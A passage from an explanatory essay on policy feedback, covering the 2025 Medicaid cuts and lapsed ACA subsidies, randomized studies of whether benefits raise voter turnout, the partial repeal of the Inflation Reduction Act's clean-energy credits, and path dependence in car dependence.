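These provisions follow Pierson's account of how governments make cuts less politically risky. Most of the losses come after an election, state officials have to administer them, and the work requirement separates recipients whom voters consider deserving from those they do not. A $50 billion fund for rural health care compensated some hospitals that would lose money. Supporters argued that the requirement would encourage work and reserve Medicaid for people who needed it. Critics replied that many people who already worked would lose coverage over paperwork, and they might blame a missed form or a state agency instead of Congress.

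Medicaid's defenders therefore influenced how Congress made the cut but did not prevent it. Republican senators who had warned against reducing Medicaid, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, voted for the law. The law also extended tax cuts that their party badly wanted, so opposing it to protect Medicaid would have meant voting against the tax cuts too.

### The subsidies that expired

In 2021 Congress increased the marketplace subsidies and, for the first time, offered them to people with incomes above 400 percent of the poverty line. A 2022 law extended these changes through 2025. Marketplace enrollment doubled from about 12 million in 2021 to about 24 million in 2025. Much of the growth was in Republican-led states that had not expanded Medicaid, such as Texas and Florida. By 2025 almost 22 million people received a subsidy, enough to form a powerful constituency. But like the monthly child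 payments, which had already ended, the enhanced subsidies would end unless Congress acted.

Funding the government required 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democratic minority refused to supply the votes Republicans lacked without an extension of the subsidies. The government shut down on October 1, 2025, for 43 days, the longest shutdown in American history. It reopened after eight senators in the Democratic caucus accepted a promise of a separate vote on the subsidies. In December, a three-year extension got 51 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In January 2026, 17 House Republicans joined the Democrats to pass an extension in the House, but the subsidies had already lapsed and the Senate did not revive them.

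Most of the public sided with the Democrats. Early in the dispute, 78 percent of adults, including 59 percent of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend the subsidies, according to SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll*. SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2025) found that about three-quarters of adults still supported an extension during the shutdown, but support among Republicans had fallen to half. Republican leaders described the subsidies as an expensive pandemic measure that mostly benefited insurers. KFF also found that opinion of the ACA as a whole dipped in January, mainly among Republicans, before it began to recover.

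This is the opposite of what Mettler and her colleagues found among Republicans in 2018. A threat to benefits evidently does not always win over the other party's voters. In 2017 Republican politicians had to defend a replacement that would take away coverage, but in 2025 they could present the issue as Democrats demanding more money. Republicans who used the marketplaces were less persuaded. About seven in ten wanted the subsidies restored, according to Protect Our Care's *KFF poll spells trouble for the GOP, disaster for working families*, a campaign group's summary of a KFF survey. This suggests that receiving the benefit mattered, but marketplace customers were too small a part of the Republican electorate to change most Republican legislators' votes.

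KFF estimated that subsidized customers' premium payments would rise by an average of 114 percent in 2026, AARP reported. About 23 million people still signed up for that year, only about a million fewer than in 2025. That drop understates the loss, however, because some people drop their plans when the bills arrive, and others choose cheaper plans with higher out-of-pocket costs. In a later KFF survey, one in ten people who had marketplace coverage in 2025 were uninsured, according to Protect Our Care's *Coverage Losses Mount, Affordability Fears Rise After Republican Health Care Cuts*.

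By March 2026, three-quarters of registered voters had told KFF that health costs would affect their vote in the midterms, although they may have intended to vote for the same party anyway. KFF expected few candidates to call for repeal, which Republicans had routinely done a decade earlier. Some instead blamed the ACA for rising costs and called it the "Unaffordable Care Act". They could point to premiums that had risen because the enhanced subsidies had ended.

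## Whether receiving benefits makes people vote: the Oregon Medicaid lottery and other tests

Many of the people who gained most from the Affordable Care Act seldom vote. Poor adults vote much less often than richer ones, so they pose little threat to a legislator who wants to cut Medicaid. If receiving a benefit made people more likely to vote, a program would strengthen its own constituency as it grew.

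Comparing recipients with other people does not show whether receiving benefits makes people vote. Medicaid recipients are poorer than most adults and often sicker, and both poverty and illness tend to keep people from voting. In her 2018 book *Fragmented Democracy*, the political scientist Jamila Michener found that Medicaid recipients were less likely to vote than people outside the program, even after she adjusted for measurable differences. Some of that gap may come from how the program treats them. But people often sign up after losing a job or falling ill, and either could lower turnout on its own. The bias can also run the other way, since people who complete a long application may also be more likely to vote.

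### Oregon's lottery

In early 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in a Medicaid program for low-income adults, and about 90,000 joined the waiting list. The state held eight random drawings between March and September. Winners could apply for coverage if they were aged 19 to 64, had an income below the poverty line and less than $2,000 in assets, and had been uninsured for six months. In *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, Baicker and Finkelstein (2019) matched 74,922 people from the list to Oregon's voting records. They had published their analysis plan before looking at how the winners voted, which kept them from choosing whichever method gave the most striking result.

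Only about 60 percent of lottery winners applied for Medicaid, and the state rejected about half of those applications, mostly because the applicants' incomes were too high. Some people who lost the lottery got Medicaid in other ways. Winning therefore raised a person's chance of having had Medicaid by the November election by 27.1 percentage points.

Comparing only the winners who enrolled with everyone else would bring back the original problem, because enrolling took effort and a low enough income. Baicker and Finkelstein instead compared all the winners with all the losers, and then scaled up the difference:

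effect of coverage = effect of winning on turnout ÷ effect of winning on coverage = 0.69 ÷ 0.271 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Suppose 1,000 people win the lottery and 1,000 lose. About 271 more winners than losers get Medicaid, and about 7 more vote. If all 7 extra votes came from the 271 people who gained coverage, coverage raised their turnout by about 2.5 percentage points.

Among people who lost the lottery, 34 percent voted in November 2008. Medicaid raised turnout by about 2.5 percentage points, to between 36 and 37 percent. Baicker and Finkelstein report this as an increase of about 7 percent, measured relative to the original 34 percent.

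| Group | Turnout among lottery losers | Estimated effect of coverage | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33.8% | +2.5 points | 0.073 |
| Men | 29.6% | +5.4 points | 0.004 |
| Women | 37.2% | +0.4 points | 0.831 |
| Counties that Obama won | 34.6% | +3.6 points | 0.048 |
| Other counties | 32.4% | +0.8 points | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if coverage had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the overall result just misses statistical significance. It becomes significant when Baicker and Finkelstein adjust for whether people had voted in 2006 or 2007, which lowers the estimate slightly, to 2.2 points. The evidence for an effect on men is much stronger, although nobody has a good explanation for why Medicaid would affect men's turnout and not women's. The difference between counties could easily be due to chance, because the two estimates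 are 2.8 points apart and each has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Insurance or a registration form?

The scaling is valid only if winning the lottery affected voting solely through Medicaid coverage. Baicker and Finkelstein point out that this may be false. A 1993 federal law requires public assistance offices to offer their clients voter registration, so a winner could have registered while applying for Medicaid and then been turned down. Winning something from the government might also make people feel better about the government. In either case, the 0.69-point effect of winning would still be correct, but it would measure the effect of being allowed to apply, and the 2.5-point estimate would overstate the effect of coverage.

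Some evidence supports the registration explanation. By June 2010, Medicaid had raised registration by an estimated 2.1 points, close to the rise in voting, and the increases were again larger among men and in Democratic counties. However, none of these registration estimates is statistically significant. The timing also fits, since the state was sending out applications in the months just before a presidential election.

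Baicker and Finkelstein found no increase in turnout in the November 2010 midterm, and they conclude that the effect was probably temporary. The Oregon data alone are too imprecise to establish this. In late 2009 Oregon began a new lottery that people who had lost the first one could enter, which made them a much less useful comparison group. The more precise of the two estimates for 2010 is a fall of 5.2 points, but the margin of error is more than 8 points, so the data are also consistent with a lasting gain of 2.5 points. In the smaller elections held between May 2008 and June 2010, the estimate was an increase of 2.4 points, although this too could be due to chance.

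### Gaining and losing Medicaid elsewhere

The case for a temporary effect depends partly on evidence from the 2014 Medicaid expansion. Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances compared counties near the borders between states that expanded the program and states that did not. Registration rose in the expansion states and was still higher in 2016. Turnout rose in the 2014 midterm but not in the 2016 presidential election.

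In Oregon, the gain appeared in a presidential election but not in the next midterm. The type of election therefore cannot explain both results, but a short-lived effect can. Baicker and Finkelstein find the similarity striking because Oregon's lottery was an administrative solution to a shortage of places, while the 2014 expansion was part of a bitter national political dispute. They are puzzled that the effect faded, since better finances and health should last as long as the coverage does, and other research suggests that voting is habit-forming.

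Other studies of the 2014 expansion are inconclusive. Jake Haselswerdt found that turnout in that year's congressional elections was higher where Medicaid enrollment had grown more. But anger among the law's opponents can also raise a district's turnout, so his result does not show that the additional voters were new recipients. Charles Courtemanche, James Marton and Aaron Yelowitz used a national survey to study the whole law, including its private coverage, and found no clear effect on registration or turnout. An effect of Oregon's size would be hard to detect in such a survey. If 10 percent of a state's adults gained coverage and their turnout rose by 2.5 points, the state's turnout would rise by only a quarter of a point.

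People who lose Medicaid may become less likely to vote. In 2005 Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its program to save money. Haselswerdt and Michener found that turnout afterward was lower in counties where more people had lost coverage. Their study also relies on county totals, and Tennessee did not choose those counties at random. Still, the finding is the opposite of what one might expect from 1981, when pensioners flooded Congress with letters about proposed changes to Social Security.

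The difference may be that the pensioners were responding to a threat. They still had their benefits, and they had organizations to tell them what was about to happen. People whom a state has already removed from Medicaid have less money, worse access to care, and no benefit left to protect. If Tennessee is a guide, some of the people who lose Medicaid under the 2025 budget law's work requirement will drop out of politics and will not vote against the politicians responsible in 2028.

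Receiving help can also reduce turnout. An American experiment called Moving to Opportunity used a lottery to give poor families housing assistance to move to better neighborhoods. Claudine Gay found that those who received it voted less, perhaps because moving separated them from people they knew. Another study that Baicker and Finkelstein cite found that the welfare reforms of the 1990s, which pushed people off cash aid, increased voting among low-income women in presidential elections. This fits the earlier finding that the old cash welfare program discouraged recipients from taking part in politics.

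### Cash in Mexico

Health insurance changes several things at once, including people's finances, health and contact with government. Experiments with cash can isolate the effects of some of these changes.

In 1997 Mexico began a program called Progresa, which paid poor rural families an average of about $35 a month, roughly a quarter of their income, if their children attended school and the families went to medical checkups and health talks. To evaluate the program, the government randomly chose which of several hundred villages would enter early. De La O (2013), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, used this random assignment to study the 2000 presidential election, which the ruling party lost. Early enrollment raised turnout by 7 percent and the ruling party's share of the vote by 9 percent, but did not change support for the opposition. De La O concluded that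 the program had brought the ruling party's own supporters to the polls without converting anyone.

This well-known finding may be wrong. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, reanalyzed the experiment with corrected data and different statistical methods and found no effect on support for the ruling party. They also found none in their own large experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance program. The effect of Progresa is hard to measure partly because the government assigned the program by village, but Mexico counts votes by polling precinct, which can include several villages. De La O's turnout estimate relies on the same precinct data as the estimate for the ruling party, so it is also uncertain.

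### Fewer conditions in Finland

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, while another 173,000 stayed on ordinary unemployment benefits. Recipients kept the basic income if they found a job or stopped looking for one. People in the comparison group lost their benefits when they found work and risked losing them if they didn't search for it. The two payments were worth about the same, so for people who remained unemployed, the experiment mainly changed the rules attached to the money.

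Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, checked who voted in the municipal elections of April 2017, four months after the payments began. They could follow only 655 of the 2,000 recipients because many places did not yet keep electronic voting records. Turnout was 36 percent in the comparison group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

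The researchers had expected the payments to matter most to people who vote occasionally. They used age, education and other characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to vote, and looked separately at the middle half. Turnout rose by 6.5 points in this group but did not rise among the people least or most likely to vote. In the national election of 2019, a few months after the payments had ended, the middle group's turnout was still 4.9 points higher. By 2021 the difference had shrunk to 3.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect faded more slowly than in the American Medicaid studies.

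Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for most of 2017 and did not rise among those who had work. This suggests that extra money did not cause the increase, since only recipients who found jobs were richer than they would have been without the experiment. Recipients also expressed more trust in parliament and politicians. Hirvonen and colleagues infer that people voted more because the authorities had stopped supervising them so closely. This would be an interpretive effect, in which recipients learned from the rules that the government trusted them.

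The evidence for that explanation is thinner than the evidence that turnout rose. The experiment included too few people with jobs to show that they responded differently from the unemployed. The data on trust come from a telephone survey that reached 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group. Recipients also continued to deal with the employment service. In the first year, 65 percent of them drew up a job-search plan with a caseworker, compared with 70 percent of the comparison group. They had mainly escaped the penalty for refusing. Recipients also knew that the government had picked them for a famous experiment, while most people in the comparison group did not know they were part of one, so some recipients may have voted because they felt noticed.

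### A thousand dollars a month

Unlike Finland's trial, the American guaranteed-income trial gave people much more money without changing how the government treated them. Nonprofit organizations paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the larger payments had no effect on voting or other political participation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual difference in turnout between people whose incomes differ by a similar amount. Richer Americans' higher turnout is therefore probably due to other things, such as their education or the people they know, and not to having more cash to spend.

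Interviews with the participants support this finding. OpenResearch, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Key Findings*, that almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation. Those who had become more active usually gave another reason. One woman started going to political events because of a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic. Recipients did come to view their state's governor slightly more favorably, possibly because they were in a better mood, although the governor had nothing to do with the payments.

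These results do not rule out an effect from a government payment of $1,000 a month. The trial was deliberately designed to isolate the effect of income, so recipients had no politician to thank and no program to defend by voting. In Alaska, where the state pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, one study found that larger payments increased turnout. That study compares states over time, which is less reliable than an experiment, but the contrast is what one would expect if it matters whether recipients can trace a benefit to the government.

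Money may also affect voting more in some circumstances than others. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, the study of old-age assistance under Roosevelt, found that the generosity of the payments mattered more for participation than the stigma attached to them. Those recipients were very poor, and their checks came from the government. Income during childhood may have a delayed effect. After a Native American tribe began sharing its casino profits with its members, parents did not vote more, but children from the poorer half of families became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, according to VoxEU's *Low voter turnout increasing household income may help*. Such an effect would take decades to help a program, and the new voters might not connect the program with their upbringing.

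### Small effects and strong defenders

Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, collected 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how policies affect citizens' attitudes and political activity. Most were not statistically significant. Only 94 had enough information to put on a common scale. Their average was 0.13, so when a policy measure differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap between people or places, the outcome differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Effects on participation were larger than effects on general political attitudes such as trust in government, as Campbell had concluded from reading the literature.

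Even 0.13 may be too high, because Larsen left out unpublished work and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Most of the studies also used data from a single point in time, which made it hard to separate a program's effects from differences in who was in it. The randomized experiments avoid that problem. Apart from the disputed results from Mexico, the trials of Medicaid and cash found that benefits raised the average recipient's turnout in the first election afterward by between zero and about 3 percentage points, while the housing assistance in Moving to Opportunity lowered turnout.

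If coverage raised turnout by 2.5 points, as in Oregon, among the 14.8 million people covered by the ACA's Medicaid expansion, it would have added roughly 370,000 votes in a presidential election with well over 100 million voters. Not all of those votes would go to the program's defenders, and in Oregon, Medicaid had no measurable effect on party registration. An increase of this size could decide a close race in one state, but it would not worry most legislators, and it might not last until the next election.

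Some effects on voters last for generations. *Dissecting Racial Politicization* (Avenancio Leon, Howard and Mullins, 2026) studied people exposed to the Food Stamp program as it spread across the country in the 1960s and 1970s. Half a century later, Black voters among them were more likely to register and vote as Democrats. But the researchers attribute the lasting effects to parties that turned the program into a political issue, and they describe the public as more polarized than grateful. Politicizing a program this way can increase its support in one group while reducing it in another.

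The easiest lesson for program designers to apply is that offering voter registration on an application form can bring in new voters whether or not the applicant gets the benefit, although people who move must register again. How officials treat recipients also seems to affect turnout, at least among people who were already close to voting. The evidence that extra income raises turnout among adults is the weakest. The threat of losing a benefit can produce a quick reaction, as in 1981, but only if someone warns the recipients in time.

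Turnout is also a narrow measure of political strength. A recipient who would have voted anyway may start choosing candidates by their position on the program, or may write to a legislator, and neither would appear in voting records. Recipients may not need to do either if others defend the program. The governors and hospitals that defended Medicaid in 2017 were protecting billions of dollars in federal money, and they would have done so even if its recipients had voted no more often than before.

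## The clean-energy tax credits of 2022 and their repeal in 2025

The Democrats who wrote the Inflation Reduction Act hoped its beneficiaries would defend it. They had reason to expect an attempt at repeal, because the act passed Congress without a Republican vote before President Biden signed it in August 2022. It was the largest climate law in American history, and most of its climate money went to tax credits for companies and households that invested in clean energy. Less than three years later, the 2025 budget law, which also cut Medicaid, ended many of those credits.

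### Factories in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). A company that built a solar farm and met wage standards could claim 30 percent of the cost, or 40 percent if it built in an "energy community", usually an area that had depended on fossil fuels. Other credits paid manufacturers for the batteries and solar parts they made, and gave drivers up to $7,500 toward an electric car.

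Politically, the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy credits were meant to win over voters and businesses in places with little interest in climate policy by bringing them jobs and tax revenue. Companies did invest in such places. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) counted about $421 billion in eligible private projects announced between August 2022 and September 2024, of which $327 billion, more than three-quarters, was in districts with Republican representatives. Cheap land and energetic state recruiters had helped attract this investment, and some of the projects would have gone ahead without the Act.

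### The Republicans who might have saved the credits

Mihan and Fankhauser published their brief at the University of Oxford in January 2025, as Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Republicans could lose only a few of their own votes in the House and still pass a repeal. Eighteen of their members had written to Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 to ask him to keep the credits, and 14 of them were still in the House. Mihan and Fankhauser identified another 18 possible opponents of repeal by scoring members on the investment in their districts, the competitiveness of their seats and their votes on environmental bills. They concluded that these 32 Republicans made a large-scale repeal difficult, but warned that party leaders might get even the letter's signers to vote for it.

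In the brief's data, only two of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment had signed the letter, which should have made the forecast less hopeful.

On March 9, 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to Jason Smith, chairman of the House tax-writing committee, to ask for "targeted and pragmatic" changes. They argued that companies had planned around the credits and that ending some of them would immediately raise electricity bills. They did not threaten to vote against a bill. One signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, had a $7.6 billion Hyundai vehicle and battery plant in his district, but he said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

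In May, 14 of the signers repeated their request in a joint statement. Another 38 Republicans demanded full repeal, and House leaders made the bill stricter to satisfy them. The House passed it by 215 to 214, so a single switched vote would have defeated it. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted for the bill and that the other, Andrew Garbarino, missed the vote but had intended to support it.

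The signers then appealed to the Senate. In June, 13 House Republicans wrote that they were "proud" to have prevented a full repeal and asked senators to soften the bill, which nearly all of the 13 had just voted for. The House approved the Senate's version on July 3 by four votes. Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick were the only Republicans to vote no, according to Axios (2025). All 21 signers of the March letter voted yes, and the bill would have failed if two of them had voted no.

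Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 possible opponents in the Oxford brief who voted against the final law. He had the strongest environmental voting record among House Republicans, and the brief listed no clean-energy investment in his district.

### What ended and what survived

The Congressional Research Service describes the main changes in two reports.

| Credit | After the 2025 budget law |
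|---|---|
| Electric cars and trucks | Ended for vehicles bought after September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar power | Projects must start construction before July 5, 2026, or produce power before 2028 |
| Clean hydrogen | Plants must start construction before 2028, instead of 2033 |
| Manufacturing of clean-energy parts | Wind parts and critical minerals lose it sooner; projected cost falls by about half |
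| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Full credit if construction starts before 2033 |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse |
| Biofuels and other clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel |

Households lost their credits soonest. Congress's tax estimators expected ending the three vehicle credits, one of which went to businesses, to save about $190 billion through 2034. These credits were more traceable than a subsidy to a factory, because a buyer could easily see that the government had paid for part of the car. But only about 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a person who had already bought a car lost nothing when the credit ended, whereas a pensioner whose benefits were cut would lose money every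 month. Even continuing payments may not build political support. Umit (2021), in *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes*, followed households in Germany, Britain and Switzerland and found that installing subsidized solar panels did not change their political attitudes, although the panels brought in income.

Congress also spared most companies that had already started building. Wind and solar developers who had begun construction before 2025 kept the older versions of their credits. An earlier estimate put the savings from repealing the Act's additions to those credits at $106 billion, but the 2025 law saved nothing from them. Exempting these projects was a form of the compensation Pierson described. The companies that lost most had not yet started their projects, and nobody could identify the workers they would have hired.

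As it tried to save the credits, the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, spent $3.8 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than seven times as much as in the first (Axios 2025). Its members won only a delay. The House bill would have denied the credits to wind and solar projects that had not started within 60 days. Republican senators, including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, extended that deadline to a year and removed a new tax on wind and solar from the Senate's own draft. Joni Ernst, also of Iowa, had proposed allowing projects that started by the end of 2027, but her amendment never came to a vote, according to Latitude Media's *The clean energy takeaways of the reconciliation bill*.

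Other industries did better. The House had voted to end the nuclear credits early, but the final law left them mostly intact (Morgan Lewis, *The Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Nuclear Tax Incentives*, 2025). Investors in large batteries told McDonnell they had narrowly escaped cuts (*Batteries spared in Trump's assault on green tax credits*, 2025). Biofuel producers gained two more years of tax credits. Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota had told Brugger in March that some Midwestern Republicans "absolutely have red lines" on farm-based fuels, though they had not announced them. The oil industry's main trade group had lobbied on the carbon-capture credit.

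Farmers, oil companies and the nuclear industry had Republican allies long before 2022, so the survival of their credits is weak evidence that the Act built a constituency. The manufacturing credit is stronger evidence, because the Act created it, much of the factory investment went to Republican districts, and about half of its projected value survived. But many Republicans also wanted American factories to compete with China, and they might have kept part of the credit for that reason alone.

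### Credit for the governor

Legislators would have had more to fear from voters over repeal if voters had known what the Act did for their towns. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested this with three national surveys in 2024, covering 5,026 adults. They measured the distance from each person's ZIP code to the nearest new project, because people's own reports of what was nearby might depend on their politics. They compared people in the same state, adjusting for differences such as local income and education.

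People in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to say they had seen a new clean-energy project. But they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible for such projects, even near factories already operating, and this held for both Democrats and Republicans. The surveys could have missed a small effect, but they rule out one larger than about 7 points.

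In the two surveys that asked about responsibility, 49 percent of people gave substantial credit to their governor and 41 percent to Biden, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. The question asked who had brought clean-energy investment to "your state", which may have favored governors. Fifty-three percent of Democrats credited Biden, compared with 31 percent of Republicans.

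Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies, which had to work with both parties, most often thanked governors and local officials. When the administration commented, it mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021 more often than the Inflation Reduction Act.

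In Heatmap News' *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian described visiting Weirton, West Virginia, where a company was building a battery factory on the site of an old steel mill. When he asked a local politician who was responsible for it, the man laughed and named Baby Dog, the pet that Governor Jim Justice took to public events. The state had offered the company its own incentives, so Justice deserved some of the credit. Gazmararian doubts that more prominent White House advertising would have helped, since putting Biden's name on a factory might have turned Republicans against it. He thinks unions and civic groups could have explained the federal role more persuasively.

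### Factory towns and the 2024 election

The new factories did little for Democrats at the polls. Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared voters in counties that received clean-energy factories under Biden with those in similar counties that did not. Their paper for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, found no gain for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* used a similar comparison and estimated that announced investments raised the Democratic vote share by 0.15 points, with a range of −0.1 to 0.4.

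Democrats may have gained votes in some places even though the average effect was zero. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no general effect, but a 2 to 3 point Democratic gain in counties that faced both import competition and pressure to cut industrial emissions. Residents there may have seen a battery plant as a replacement for lost factories. But this result is about presidential votes and does not show that anyone pressed a Republican legislator to save the credits.

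Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, one in Marshall, Michigan, and one in Hardin County, Kentucky. The companies planned to employ 1,700 people in Michigan and 5,000 in Kentucky. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly credited their states, which had bought land and offered subsidies. They also thought the plants would survive a repeal because the companies had already spent so much. Leaders of the building trades unions understood the federal role much better, but one said he had trouble convincing his members that Trump would undo policies that helped them.

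The plants' opponents organized more effectively. In August 2024, three candidates for the Marshall Township board campaigned against the incumbents' support for the Ford plant and won by wide margins. People who disliked the noise or the loss of farmland already voted in the township, while many of the future workers lived elsewhere and did not yet have jobs at the plant.

Opinion about renewable energy itself may have improved in the places that qualified for larger credits under the Act. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared these "energy communities" with areas that had similar fossil-fuel employment but did not qualify because their unemployment was below the national average. After the Act passed, support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose 5 points more in the energy communities. Among Republicans there it rose 10.5 points,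 from a base of 50 percent. Support for carbon limits and stricter clean-air rules did not change, which suggests that people were responding to something about renewable projects rather than becoming environmentalists.

People in places that got more renewable energy became more willing to require it, which is the opposite of a thermostatic response. The comparison assumes that opinion in areas with higher unemployment would otherwise have followed the same path. Balkir also found that two-thirds of the extra renewable capacity in energy communities had been planned before the Act, so residents may have been reacting partly to projects they would have received anyway. His results are compatible with those of Gazmararian and colleagues, because a person can come to like wind farms without knowing that Biden subsidized them, and can support a state requirement while voting for a legislator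 who ends the federal credit.

### Time, traceability and party loyalty

The public did not demand the repeal. In surveys by Gazmararian and colleagues, 66 percent of adults, including half of Republicans, thought clean-energy projects were good for the economy. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* notes that the Act, unlike the Affordable Care Act, never provoked a mass protest movement, and credits its design, though it is easier to avoid opposition than to create defenders.

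The Act's supporters can fairly say that it had too little time. Social Security was still weak after ten years, and many of the new factories had not opened by 2025. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that an earlier start would have helped, because both states had courted carmakers for decades and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the Act passed. But their argument rests on two plants, and it does not rule out a stronger constituency where the Act was decisive and workers had been employed for years.

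Republican legislators had little to fear from voters, who could not easily trace the credits' benefits to the Act. The 21 signers, however, knew exactly what the credits did for their districts, so party loyalty better explains why they gave way. As with the Medicaid cuts, they could not vote against this part of the bill without opposing the tax cuts and most of Trump's domestic agenda. The 38 advocates of full repeal could bargain harder. Inside Climate News reports that only 10 of them had projects funded by the Act in their districts, and that 28 held seats so Republican that they had more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

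Organized interests, not party loyalty, help explain why some credits survived. They protected some technologies more successfully than they protected the Act's climate goals. Princeton researchers estimated that the 2025 law would reduce investment in electricity and clean fuels by $500 billion over ten years, ESG Dive reported. Hart argues in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining* that the surviving support for geothermal, advanced nuclear and storage may eventually cut global emissions more than the lost credits would have. That depends on whether those technologies become cheap enough to spread abroad.

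Developers hurried to start wind and solar projects before the July 2026 deadline, according to Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026). Much of the loss will therefore come later. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that canceled projects might mobilize people more than new ones did. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both battery plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers. If those workers never connected their jobs with federal policy, they may blame Ford for the layoffs.

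## Car dependence and the highway lobby

Cars and highways have had a century to gain defenders, while the clean-energy credits had less than three years. Most Americans get no government check for driving, but they have bought cars and chosen homes on the assumption that driving will stay easy and fairly cheap. A restriction on driving therefore threatens something they already own, and they can oppose it without admiring highways. This is lock-in, and economists have a model of how it develops.

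### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrowed the idea from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who listed four conditions that produce it:

- Set-up costs. A road network or a car factory costs a great deal before anyone benefits, so its owners have good reason to keep using it.
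- Learning. People get better at using and building a technology with practice, and their experience leads to improvements.
- Coordination. A technology is worth more to each user when others use it too. More drivers bring more roads, repair shops and filling stations, which attract more drivers.
- Adaptive expectations. People try to pick the technology they expect to win, which helps it win.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gets 10 points of value from the favorite or 6 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier user of the one they choose. For someone who prefers B:

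value of A = 6 + 0.5 × users of A

value of B = 10 + 0.5 × users of B

| Users of A | Users of B | Value of A to this person | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 20 | B |
| 28 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 29 | 20 | 20.5 | 20 | A |
| 129 | 20 | 70.5 | 20 | A |

Once A is nine users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user. Chance will eventually give one technology such a lead, but nobody can predict which. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would rescue B at first, but a hundred users later it would have to exceed 50.

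The winner can also be the worse choice. If each user added 0.6 to B's value instead of 0.5, a population of 149 people would all be better off on B, including those who prefer A. But A could still win if it got far enough ahead early. Arthur (1989) reached the same conclusions in general form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. They could apply to any technology that improves as it spreads, perhaps including AI.

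Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often stay with an inferior option. They argue that if an alternative will clearly be better in the long run, an investor can profit by supporting it until it catches up. Pierson accepts that this argument has merit but notes that investors cannot capture many of the benefits, such as those of a well-placed cluster of industries. He thinks the remedy works even less well in politics, because politicians look only a few years ahead and political institutions favor existing policies.

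Increasing returns help explain why so many American places ended up with no practical alternative to cars, but they are less useful for explaining why people adopted cars in the first place. Cars were faster than the alternatives for many trips and spread in every rich country, so they are a poor example of an inferior technology becoming dominant by chance.

### Streets before the car

Politics helped cars gain their early lead. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes the American city street of about 1920 as a place where people walked freely and children played. Motor vehicles killed more than 200,000 Americans over the following decade, and much of the public blamed drivers. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and auto clubs campaigned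 against the measure, and voters rejected it.

Norton argues that the Cincinnati petition alarmed the industry into organizing. Dealers, manufacturers and auto clubs began to argue that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians who got in the way were at fault. They popularized the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an unsophisticated country person. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and a national model ordinance of 1928 drew on them. In terms of the example, these rules raised the basic value of driving and lowered that of walking while many city families still had no car.

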